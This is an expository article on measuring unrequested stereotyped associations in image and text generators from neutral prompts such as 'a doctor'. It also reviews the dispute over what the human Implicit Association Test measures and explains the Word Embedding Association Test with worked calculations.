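# Measuring the harmful associations that generative models add to neutral prompts

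## Neutral prompts, defaults and what counts as an unrequested association

Generative models turn a written request, or prompt, into new text or images. Prompts tend to be short, and the output nearly always contains details the prompt didn't specify. Someone who types "a doctor" into an image generator gets a particular person, with a face, an age, a skin tone, clothes and, to most viewers, a gender. Researchers who study bias in these models want to know which details the models tend to add, whether those details follow social stereotypes, and how to measure this with ordinary prompts rather than prompts meant to provoke.

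### From "a doctor" to a picture of one

A typical image generator converts the words into a list of numbers, starts from a field of random noise, and removes the noise step by step until a picture that fits the numbers is left. The noise differs from run to run, so the doctor does too. The list of things two words leave open is long. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) gives gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, clothing colour, number of people, background, viewpoint and time of day as examples. For details like these, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, expect a model to fall back on correlations in its training data. Their example is "a boss addressing workers", which might well produce a masculine-looking boss although English lets the writer leave the boss's gender out. (German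 is less accommodating. A writer normally has to pick *Arzt* or *Ärztin*, so a prompt that is neutral in English may stop being neutral in translation.)

A language model writes piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities, and a story about a doctor can run for several sentences before a pronoun or first name indicates the doctor's gender. A realistic picture has much less room to leave gender open. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest working around this by drawing a stick figure, showing the doctor from behind, or returning a varied set of pictures instead of one. The last is probably the most practical, but somebody still has to decide what variation the set should include. Some systems also have a language model rewrite the request before the image model receives it, so the user may type "a doctor" while the image model gets "a female doctor in her fifties".

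Adding details is therefore not a fault in itself, though Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, come close to treating it as one. They also use "a doctor" as an example, and they define an "attribute hallucination" as a case where the prompt names an object without attributes and the image shows an attribute that the prompt does not imply. They rightly object that existing evaluations mostly check whether the requested things appear, so a man in a white coat always passes as a doctor. Read literally, though, their definition covers every realistic picture of a doctor, because a visible person must have some attributes that the prompt does not imply.

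What counts as an addition also depends heavily on the meaning of "imply". A wedding seems to imply at least two people, and cutting a cake implies something to cut it with. It is less clear whether "a doctor" implies a white coat. Kasaei and Rohban count the coat as an addition, but other people would call it part of the job. The word "consistently" recurs in their examples and makes the idea workable, because it limits the concern to patterns, such as nearly every doctor being male, rather than a single male doctor.

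### The terms

A *neutral prompt* is an ordinary request that leaves the attribute under study unspecified and is not meant to provoke harm. An *explicit prompt* names the attribute. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), a study of image generators, pairs prompts such as "an architect" and "Female architect". *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses triplets that keep the scene the same, such as a person sprinting on a track field, a Black person doing so, and a White person doing so.

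The *default* is the attribute a model most often supplies when the prompt doesn't specify it. A default is specific to a model and a prompt, and can only be identified from many outputs. Two models can have the same default but differ greatly in its strength. For example, if 55 out of 100 doctors generated by one model look like men, and 95 out of 100 generated by another do, both models default to men.

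An *association* is a link between a subject and an attribute, and it is *unrequested* when the model supplies it without being prompted to. A *stereotype* is narrower: a widely recognised belief that ties a social group to a trait, role or value. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) adds that stereotyping treats members of a group as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and that it can be flattering or neutral as well as hostile.

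A model can have a strong default without stereotyping any social group, as when it always gives doctors a stethoscope. Users may also want to keep some associations with social groups. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman gives the example of associating women with yoga, assuming that more women than men practise it in Western countries. Finding an unrequested association therefore does not establish that anyone should object to it.

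A prompt can be neutral only with respect to particular attributes. The sprinter prompt leaves race open, but it implies athleticism, which a familiar stereotype links to race. In *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) tested prompts that they call "seemingly neutral", including "an attractive person", "a person cleaning" and "a terrorist". None of the three names a gender or an ethnicity, but the first involves a judgement of beauty, the second describes work that many people already link to women, and the third carries such a strong moral judgement that it is hard to call neutral.

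"A doctor" has the same property in a milder form, because it leaves gender open but specifies a well-paid, respected occupation. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) deliberately uses this. Some of its story prompts give the characters no particular rank, while others make one character dominant and another subordinate, such as an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need. The doctor prompt specifies who has power but leaves everyone's race and gender open, so an evaluator can see which identities the model gives to the doctor and which to the patient.

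### Three things an evaluator might object to

An evaluator who generates a hundred pictures of "a doctor" might object to the results for different reasons. The count may be skewed, with ninety of the doctors looking like men. A trait may differ between groups, with white doctors in gleaming offices and Black doctors in run-down ones. Or a group may be missing, with no doctors who use a wheelchair or wear a headscarf.

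These complaints call for different evidence. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied photo-tagging systems. Two of the methods it distinguishes are searching for items known in advance to be bad and comparing how outputs are distributed across groups. Only the comparison can detect a skewed count of male doctors, because each picture of a male doctor is unobjectionable on its own.

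A demeaning trait can sometimes be visible in a single output, though often only in combination with something else. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that neither the words "an angry person" nor a portrait of a Black woman is offensive, but producing that portrait in response to those words may reproduce an old stereotype. In the offices example, each picture is also harmless, and the problem is the contrast between them. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) similarly distinguishes disparaging remarks, which can hurt immediately, from stereotyping and erasure (the failure to represent a group), which become apparent mainly across many outputs.

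Absence is the hardest of these to catch because, as Corvi and colleagues note, it often consists of a lack of representation, which leaves no offending sentence or image to point at. A group can also be missing from a sample by chance. If a group makes up 1% of doctors and a model reproduces that share exactly, a set of 100 pictures will still contain nobody from the group about 37% of the time (0.99^100). With 300 pictures, the chance falls to about 5%. An evaluator also has to think of the group before noticing that it is missing.

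The harm these associations can do is usually called *representational harm*, meaning harm done by how a group is portrayed, demeaned or left out, rather than by the loss of a job or a loan. An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men does not take a job away from any woman, but it may affect who viewers think belongs in the profession.

Researchers disagree about where such harm occurs. Chien and Danks, in a 2024 taxonomy that Corvi and colleagues discuss, locate it in people's psychological states, such as their beliefs and feelings. On that view, counting pictures cannot establish harm without a study of the people who see them. Corvi and colleagues separate a system's behaviour from its effects on the world, but they hold that one effect, further entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, happens as soon as the system produces its output. A count then comes much closer to establishing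 harm, provided one accepts that reproducing a hierarchy entrenches it, which is a theoretical claim that counting cannot test.

### Why provocative prompts miss all three

Much safety testing uses hostile prompts instead of neutral ones. In *red teaming*, people or other models write prompts intended to make a system misbehave. According to *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), this research mostly aims to maximise the attack success rate, the percentage of such prompts that draw out toxic, biased or otherwise unwanted responses. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

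A prompt such as "write an insulting joke about women doctors" names the group and includes a request for the insult. If the model complies, the tester learns something useful, that the model can be made to do this, but the user requested the association. Demeaning traits that appear in responses to innocent requests are a different set, and there is no reason to assume that a list of attack prompts covers them.

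Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, warn that anyone who uses red-teaming samples to estimate how common stereotyping is in typical use is likely to overestimate it vastly. Such samples can also lead to an underestimate. A model that refuses every request for an insulting joke may still draw only male doctors when asked for "a doctor", because that prompt contains nothing to refuse. It is also hard to see how an adversarial prompt could test whether a model leaves a group out, since a tester who asks for a hospital without disabled staff has requested their absence.

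Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that treats the evaluation of generative AI as social-science measurement, say that the choice of which outputs to evaluate depends on the purpose. Outputs from adversarial use, such as red teaming, suit a team building safeguards, while outputs from typical use suit a team that wants to know what an ordinary user will encounter. Neutral prompts are meant to approximate typical use.

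### The five steps of a test

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a template that states what any evaluation measures as the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In the running example, this might be the share (amount) of masculine-looking figures (concept) in images (instances) that a given model returns for "a doctor" (population). Whatever the kind of test, the evaluator then goes through five steps to reach a finding.

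1. Choose the prompts. One prompt supports a claim about one prompt. Shieh and colleagues wrote a hundred, spread over classrooms, workplaces and personal relationships. Hullman warns that the size of an effect depends on which prompts the evaluator samples, and that with no agreed standard it is not hard to construct a large one. Her suggestion is to ask how likely the task is to come up in real use.

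2. Sample the outputs. Because the same prompt gives different results on different runs, evaluators repeat it, and Shieh and colleagues collected a thousand texts per prompt from each model. If 80 of a hundred independently generated doctors look like men, chance alone leaves a margin of about eight percentage points either way.

3. Label them. People or a judge model (a model that rates another model's output) record what each output shows. In stories the labels may come from pronouns and first names. In pictures they come from appearance, and Katzman and colleagues stress that appearance does not settle anyone's gender. The honest label is "looks like a man to this labeller".

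4. Compare with a baseline, the distribution against which the evaluator judges the outputs. Eighty men in a hundred is 30 points too many against equal shares. Against a workforce that is 60% male it is 20 points too many, and against one that is 80% male there is no excess at all. A reader who replied to Hullman's post put the difficulty well, using chief executives: people sometimes want a model to reflect the world and sometimes want it to reflect their hopes for the world, and the request seldom makes clear which.

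5. Interpret the difference. A gap between outputs and baseline is a number. To call it a stereotype, or a harm, the evaluator has to bring in a belief that people actually hold or an effect on somebody.

### Reliability and validity

An error at any step of the measurement spoils the result, and the social sciences have terms for the ways this can happen. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start from the fact that many things worth measuring are constructs, abstractions that nobody can observe directly. Socioeconomic status and stereotyping are both examples. Researchers have to infer constructs from things they can observe, and the inference can fail in several ways.

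*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher who received 6 out of 100 from one scoring model one year and 96 the next. A change in teaching ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. For example, using income to measure socioeconomic status would underestimate it for an artist who earns little but owns a great deal.

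*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the test. Some researchers ask a language model to sort words between two names, a task based on the Implicit Association Test for people. The score would have predictive validity if it predicted which character the same model makes the surgeon in a story.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) maps random and systematic error onto reliability and validity, respectively. More samples reduce random error but not systematic error. If a judge model labels every long-haired man as a woman, the measured share of women will still be wrong after ten thousand pictures, so a reliable score can be a poor measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is always a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues that it must be examined again in each new context. Evidence that a score is valid for English prompts about doctors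 therefore does not automatically carry over to prompts about chief executives or prompts in German.

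## The Implicit Association Test for people and the dispute over what it measures

The word-sorting task that some researchers give to language models is based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a test for people that Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. Psychologists have since used the IAT in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles. The idea is that people find it easier to give the same response to two things they associate than to two things they don't. Someone who links men with careers should respond faster when men's names and career words share a key than when women's names and career words do. Psychologists mostly accept that the test produces such differences in speed, but they disagree about what the differences measure. How far their objections apply to tests of language models is a separate question.

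### A session

Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, describe the standard procedure. A participant sits at a keyboard with one finger on the E key and another on the I key. Names or words appear one at a time, and the participant presses the key that belongs to each item's category. In a gender–career version, the seven blocks might run like this:

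| Block | Trials | Left key (E) | Right key (I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | men's names | women's names |
| 2 | 20 | career words | family words |
| 3 | 20 | men's names, career words | women's names, family words |
| 4 | 40 | men's names, career words | women's names, family words |
| 5 | 30 | women's names | men's names |
| 6 | 20 | women's names, career words | men's names, family words |
| 7 | 40 | women's names, career words | men's names, family words |

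Blocks 3 and 4 are *congruent* because the shared keys match the stereotype, while blocks 6 and 7 are *incongruent*. In all four, names and words alternate, so the participant has to keep both sorting rules in mind. Response time is measured from when an item appears until the correct key is pressed, so it includes the time taken to correct any mistake.

Practice with one pairing can interfere with the other, so half the participants usually start with the incongruent one. Block 5 has extra trials for the same reason. The session takes five to ten minutes, and participants never give an opinion about women and careers during the sorting task.

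### From key presses to a D score

The researcher discards blocks 1, 2 and 5, along with any response slower than ten seconds. Participants who answer more than a tenth of the remaining trials in under 300 milliseconds drop out altogether, since they are probably hitting keys without reading. The score is then

D = ½ × [(M6 − M3) / S36 + (M7 − M4) / S47]

where M6 is the mean response time in block 6, S36 is the standard deviation of all the person's times in blocks 3 and 6 together, and so on.

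A hypothetical participant averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 950 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300 across both blocks. The difference of 150 divided by 300 gives 0.50. In the longer blocks, the averages are 700 and 790 and the standard deviation is 225, so 90 divided by 225 gives 0.40. The mean of the two quotients is a D score of 0.45, in the direction of the stereotype. D can only range from -2 to 2 because the standard deviation includes the gap between the two pairings as well as the scatter within each.

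For someone exactly twice as slow on every trial, the differences double to 300 and 180 milliseconds, but so do the standard deviations, and D is still 0.45. A score in plain milliseconds would have made the slower person look twice as biased. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) introduced D partly for this reason. The size of people's scores correlated with their general slowness at about .16 under the earlier scoring method and about .04 with D. D also correlated more strongly with people's self-reported attitudes (.43 on average across four tests, up from .35), which Greenwald and colleagues took as a sign of greater validity.

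D is always a comparison, so a score of 0.45 could mean that the participant links men with careers, women with families, or both. Researchers also dispute what a score of zero means. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point of the race IAT, which pairs Black and White people with pleasant and unpleasant words, lies about half a standard deviation above zero. If so, the test overstates the share of people who prefer White people by roughly 30%.

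In their 2021 guide, Greenwald and colleagues reply with a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) covering 36 studies and 9,808 respondents. A theory of how people's associations fit together predicts that a particular line through the data should pass through the origin only if a score of zero means no difference. The line missed the origin by 0.005. This is a strong reply for anyone who accepts the theory, which Greenwald and other IAT researchers had developed.

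The choice of items can also change a score. According to the guide, categories people don't know tend to look disliked because people sort them slowly. In one experiment the "flowers" were nettles, skunkweed and poison ivy and the "insects" included butterflies, and the results differed from those with typical examples. Pilot tests that contrasted pictures of Black women with pictures of Black men seemed to measure only associations with gender, perhaps because participants could sort the pictures correctly by gender alone.

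### How steady the score is

People who take the same IAT twice often get rather different scores. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, pooled 58 studies and found an average test–retest correlation of .50. Scores from different parts of a single session are much more consistent, with an average internal consistency of .80 across 257 studies, so some of what the test measures in a session is real but temporary.

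If scores follow a bell curve, a test-retest correlation of .50 means that about a third of the people who score above the median the first time will score below it the second time. Chequer and Quinn (2021) separated the sources of variation in four IATs and reached a less favorable estimate. They attributed over half the variance to random error, another 30% to the method itself, and less than 20% to any trait of the person.

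The test's developers concede part of this. Greenwald and colleagues state in the guide that a reliability of .50 does not justify treating one score as an accurate diagnosis of an individual. They compare the IAT to a blood pressure reading, which researchers repeat because a single reading is also too noisy. In one data set, the average of eight IATs taken over two years had a reliability of .89, almost exactly what the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements predicts (8 × 0.5 / (1 + 7 × 0.5)). They add that single scores are good enough for comparing groups, because individual noise tends to cancel out.

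That reply is sound as statistics, but it fits badly with how many people meet the test. Project Implicit, a nonprofit organisation, offers IATs free online, and as Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) points out, visitors receive feedback about their own "implicit biases". (Replication Index is the blog of Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and one of the test's most persistent critics.)

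### Whether it predicts what people do

Researchers test predictive validity by correlating IAT scores with behaviour or judgements, such as body posture in a conversation with a Black stranger, verdicts in a hypothetical trial, or votes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, a later paper in the series that introduced D, pooled 122 reports with 14,900 participants, on topics ranging from consumer preferences and drug use to race. IAT scores had an average correlation of .274 with the outcomes, compared with .361 for self-reports, meaning direct questions about people's attitudes. For race, the IAT had the higher correlation, at .236 compared with .117 for self-reports. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that people may not answer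 candidly on sensitive subjects.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, reviewed 46 reports, all on race and ethnicity. They found an average correlation of about .14 between IAT scores and the outcomes studied, and .148 for Black–White comparisons. They concluded that IATs were "poor predictors" of every type of outcome except brain activity, and no better than simple questionnaires.

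*Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) attributes most of the gap to which correlations each team counted. The 2009 team included only correlations that theory or the original researchers predicted would be positive. Oswald and colleagues included any outcome that arguably measured discrimination. For example, a study might correlate how much people prefer White to Black faces with how athletic they judge a Black student to be. The 2009 rule excludes that correlation because a general preference need not predict a specific stereotype.

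The 100 correlations that were identical in both reviews averaged .259, while 52 correlations included only under the broader rule averaged .025. The broader rule also added 33 correlations about the treatment of White people alone, which averaged roughly zero. When Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek applied the 2009 rule to the 2013 data, the figure for Black–White race rose to .204.

Both rules are defensible. The narrow one tests whether the IAT predicts behaviour in situations where, in theory, it should. The broad one is closer to what an employer or a court would want to know, which is whether a score helps to identify who will discriminate. The narrow rule also relies partly on the original researchers' stated expectations, which researchers sometimes settle on after seeing the results.

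Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) then assembled 217 reports with 36,071 participants. The average correlation cited by Replication Index was lower again, at .097. Correlations ranged from .02 to .37 depending on a study's methods, so any overall average depends heavily on which kinds of study are included. Most of the studies were too small to reliably detect effects as small as the average, and many ignored measurement error.

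| Meta-analysis | Subject | Reports | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | nine areas of behaviour | 122 | .274 | 7.5% |
| Oswald and colleagues | race and ethnicity | 46 | about .14 | 2% |
| Kurdi and colleagues | behaviour between social groups | 217 | .097 | 0.9% |

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek's main argument does not depend on the larger figures. They argue that even a small effect matters if it affects many people at once or the same person repeatedly. For example, if bias lowers a candidate's chance of passing each of five selection rounds from 50% to 48%, the chance of passing all five falls by about 18%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that bias causes the lower chances and works in the same direction every time. Replication Index objects that a correlation with a test score doesn't establish a cause. Oswald's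 team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that all the meta-analyses show IAT scores to be weak predictors of discrimination, regardless of how the data are coded.

Two newer studies have narrowed the disagreement over numbers. Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton (2025) covered 1,108 studies in *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* and found that implicit and explicit attitudes each made a small, separate contribution to behaviour, with explicit attitudes contributing more.

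Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by researchers who disagree. The team included Mitchell and Tetlock, who co-wrote the critical 2013 review. They gave 2,114 White Americans indirect tests and self-report questionnaires, along with laboratory tasks that measure discrimination, and used a statistical model to correct for measurement error. Self-report explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect tests added about 2.5%.

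This is probably the best single estimate available, since people from both camps signed it. It is hard to reconcile with the 2009 finding that the IAT outperforms self-report on race. The indirect tests still have some predictive value, though, and there was some evidence that they predicted better among people with weaker mental control or less motivation to control prejudice, which is consistent with theories of automatic bias. The laboratory tasks were themselves not very reliable, and the collaborators agree that the next step is to study organisations where people are accountable for their decisions. In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, Inzlicht is less patient and argues that psychologists could have put the same effort into asking people better questions.

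### Whether changing the score changes behaviour

If the associations behind the score cause discrimination, weakening them should reduce it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies (87,418 participants) of procedures meant to change scores on the IAT and similar tests. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare procedures that no single study tested side by side.

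Scores changed, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Procedures that paired concepts, gave people a goal or put demands on their attention changed scores the most, while changing people's mood had little effect. Behaviour hardly changed, and Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that changes in scores led to changes in behaviour. Nosek, who helped to create the D score, was one of Forscher's co-authors.

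Lai, another of them, cautioned in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* that the studies mostly tested brief interventions on university students, and that several explanations remain open. One possible explanation is that any change in behaviour was too small to detect. If a score shifts by 0.3 standard deviations and its correlation with behaviour is about .1, a fully causal link would shift behaviour by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and a study would need thousands of participants to detect that. The result therefore does not rule out a causal link, but it is a reason not to expect much from a short training session, whichever explanation is right.

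### In the person or in the place

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek treat an attitude as an association in a person's mind between a group and something good or bad, and a stereotype as an association between a group and a trait. On their account, the IAT measures how strong these associations are, whether or not the person can report them. They don't equate a high score with prejudice in the ordinary sense. They told visitors to their website that many people with an automatic preference for White people do not endorse it and keep it out of their behaviour, partly through effort.

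Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, find it puzzling that average scores are robust across large groups while an individual's score is unstable over a few weeks. Young children also show about as much bias as adults, which suggests that people acquire it early, but it is odd that something learned so early changes so easily.

They answer that the test mostly picks up the thoughts that a person's surroundings bring to mind at that moment. One person's thoughts fluctuate, but averaging over many people in the same place cancels the fluctuations and leaves what those people have in common. The name is a play on the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a crowd's average guess to beat most individual guesses.

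Places seem to differ in a lasting way. Payne's slides in the National Academies' *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism* compare residents' average IAT scores with the share of the local population that was enslaved in 1860. The correlation is .37 across counties and .64 across states, and poverty, segregation and social mobility partly account for it. In Character & Context, a blog for social psychologists, Vuletich suggests that universities remove Confederate monuments and hire a more diverse faculty, instead of trying only to change how people think.

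Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that ordinary measurement error explains the same puzzles. If each person has a stable level of bias and the IAT measures it badly, individual scores will vary from one test to the next while group averages stay steady. Averaging 400 people shrinks random error twentyfold, regardless of what the test measures. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, respond that they had already proposed that the measure is noisy for individuals but informative in the aggregate. They also allow that a score could reflect both the person and the environment.

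A county's average score may be high because of what surrounds people there or because people with stable and similar attitudes live there, so we can't settle the question from county figures. Greenwald and Lai found that scores taken at the longest intervals agreed about as well as scores taken within two days, which suggests that the scores reflect something lasting. But people who stay in the same surroundings would show that pattern whether the cause was their attitudes or their surroundings. Testing the same people repeatedly before and after they move would be more informative.

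### One attitude or two

Schimmack's more basic objection is that even if the IAT measures something about a person, it may measure the same attitude as a questionnaire, only less accurately. To show that the IAT measures a separate, implicit attitude, researchers need evidence of *discriminant validity*, meaning that measures of two supposedly different things diverge. Replication Index's *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019) reports that a model with a single attitude fits the data from several studies at least as well as a model with two. The published version is titled *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct*.

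In 2003 the test's developers estimated the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes, after correcting for measurement error, at .86 for the candidates in the 2000 US presidential election, .47 for race and .23 for age. These figures are mixed evidence on whether the two kinds of attitude are distinct, though the .23 suggests that they are. However, the developers estimated the implicit attitude from two halves of the same IAT, so anything peculiar to that test, such as skill at switching between sorting rules, would count as part of the attitude and lower the correlation.

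Project Implicit researchers, quoted by Replication Index, deny that a moderate correlation makes the IAT redundant. They point out that many people are surprised by their results, and even resist them, which would be strange if the test only repeated what people say about themselves. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a test with a reliability of .50 will surprise many people by chance. Other defenders argue that even if there is only one attitude, the IAT is useful because it captures how that attitude operates when people respond quickly and don't intend to express it. In Replication Index's *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020), Schimmack answers that the test would then have to improve predictions by a useful amount, and finds no evidence that it does.

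Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) reanalyses the adversarial collaboration's data. It estimates the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes at about .74, assuming that the IAT and another indirect test are equally valid. The margin of error, .56 to .92, excludes 1, so even Schimmack's analysis leaves some room for a separate implicit attitude. Schimmack also stresses that the modest predictive power in the collaboration belongs to an error-free factor that the model estimates. An actual IAT score predicts less because it contains measurement error.

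In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2021) lists persistent problems with validity, reliability, prediction and causal influence, and draws pessimistic conclusions about the idea of implicit bias itself, not just the test. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022) reply in *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?* that these findings are anomalies only for people who think the tests cleanly measure stable, unconscious attitudes separate from conscious ones. Unstable scores and modest predictions are normal under older rival theories, in which context helps to shape the response.

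A middle position is that the IAT could give good evidence that automatic associations exist but be a poor way to find out who has the strongest ones. In this respect it may resemble the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word appears in, and nearly everyone slows down when the word "red" appears in blue. That effect is well established, but the task is poor at ranking people by how susceptible they are. *Are we capturing individual differences?* explains that this happens because psychologists keep the tasks that affect nearly everyone in much the same way, which leaves little difference between people to measure.

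### The word "implicit"

Some of the dispute arises because "implicit" has two meanings. It can describe a measure that assesses an attitude without asking about it, or a mental process that is automatic or unconscious. In 2021 Greenwald and colleagues recommended the first meaning, because researchers can easily agree on whether a test asks a direct question but find it much harder to agree on whether a response was automatic. By that definition the IAT is implicit regardless of the participant's mental processes, and a score is not evidence that the person was unaware of anything.

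Many readers will take "implicit" to mean "unconscious", and IAT researchers have encouraged them to. Greenwald and Lai open their review by stating that attitudes and stereotypes "of which the actor may lack awareness" guide behaviour. De Houwer and colleagues argued in 2009 for treating "implicit" as a synonym of "automatic". *Implicit? What do you mean?*, a review of the term's many uses, recommends that attitude researchers stop using it. The 2026 collaboration uses "indirect measures" in its title, but its summary still calls what they measure "implicit racial attitudes".

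## Association tests on word, sentence and image embeddings

The IAT measures associations through people's response times. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted it for models by replacing response time with the closeness of words in an embedding, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. The paper's Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) became the template for tests on sentences, images and speech. These tests measure associations in a model's representations rather than in its responses to prompts such as "a doctor", and those associations may or may not show up in what it writes or draws.

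### Words as lists of numbers

The 2017 study used an embedding from GloVe, a method that learns from counts of how often words occur near each other. Its developers had trained it on 840 billion words of web text, using a window of ten words, and it gives each of 2.2 million words a list of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. "Nurse" and "hospital" should therefore have similar lists, and so will "nurse" and "she" if they often appear near the same words.

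A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which ignores length and compares only direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine of two word vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, if each word had only two numbers, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

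In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the study, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note that a single comparison, such as finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman", would suggest a gender stereotype but fall far short of proving one, since most words have several meanings. They therefore compare small baskets of words, which they take from existing psychological studies instead of inventing their own.

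### The WEAT step by step

The test needs two sets of *target* words, X and Y, and two sets of *attribute* words, A and B. In the gender–career version, X contains men's names, Y women's names, A career words and B family words. The first step gives each target word w a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If "John" has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, its score is the difference, 0.10. The score is positive when a name is closer to the career words and negative when it is closer to the family words.

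The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and takes the difference:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

Suppose that John scores 0.10 and Paul 0.06, while Amy scores -0.04 and Joan -0.08. The statistic is 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28.

A permutation test then checks how often arbitrary groupings of the same names would produce a difference this large. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic exceeds that of the real split. Four names allow only six splits, and none exceeds the real split's 0.28, so the p-value by this definition is 0. Counting the real split itself raises it to 1/6, which is then the lowest p-value any test with four target words can give.

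Real tests have too many splits to check every one. Two sets of 25 words allow more than 100 trillion, so Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 at random and fitted a bell curve to the results. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* that a bell curve did not always fit their data, so they counted splits directly, including ties.

The last step is the effect size:

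d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In the example, the means are 0.08 and -0.06, so the gap is 0.14. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.073, and d is about 1.9. The maximum is 2, which requires every word in a set to have exactly the same score. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Caliskan and colleagues used the slightly larger sample version, which gives about 1.67 here, out of a possible 1.73.)

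The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are, so a value this close to the ceiling doesn't necessarily mean a very strong association. Halving all four scores halves both the gap and the standard deviation, so d is still 1.9. A gap of a thousandth would give the same result if the names separated as cleanly. Conversely, if the men scored 0.30 and -0.14 and the women 0.16 and -0.28, the gap would still be 0.14, but d would fall to about 0.6.

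The effect size d is also purely comparative, like the D score of the IAT. Adding 0.2 to every score would put all four names closer to career than to family without changing d.

### What the test found in 2017

Caliskan and colleagues looked for Implicit Association Tests (IATs) about general social attitudes that used words instead of pictures, and applied the same word lists to the GloVe embedding. They found every association they tested in the expected direction.

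| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in the embedding (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's / women's names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths / arts | male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
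| Science / arts | male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against reading across the rows to conclude that the web is more sexist about careers than people are. The variation in an IAT is between people, whereas in a WEAT it is between words, which serve as the "subjects". The 2016 draft describes an embedding as roughly the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how those people differed. A WEAT result is therefore more like a county's average IAT score than one person's. This fits the "bias of crowds" view that the IAT mostly measures what people's surroundings have in common.

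They also tested names from a well-known hiring experiment, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Those names were also closer to pleasant words in the embedding, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two word lists. This is consistent with the idea that cultural associations affect hiring, but the test uses pleasantness as a proxy for employers' decisions and does not measure the decisions themselves.

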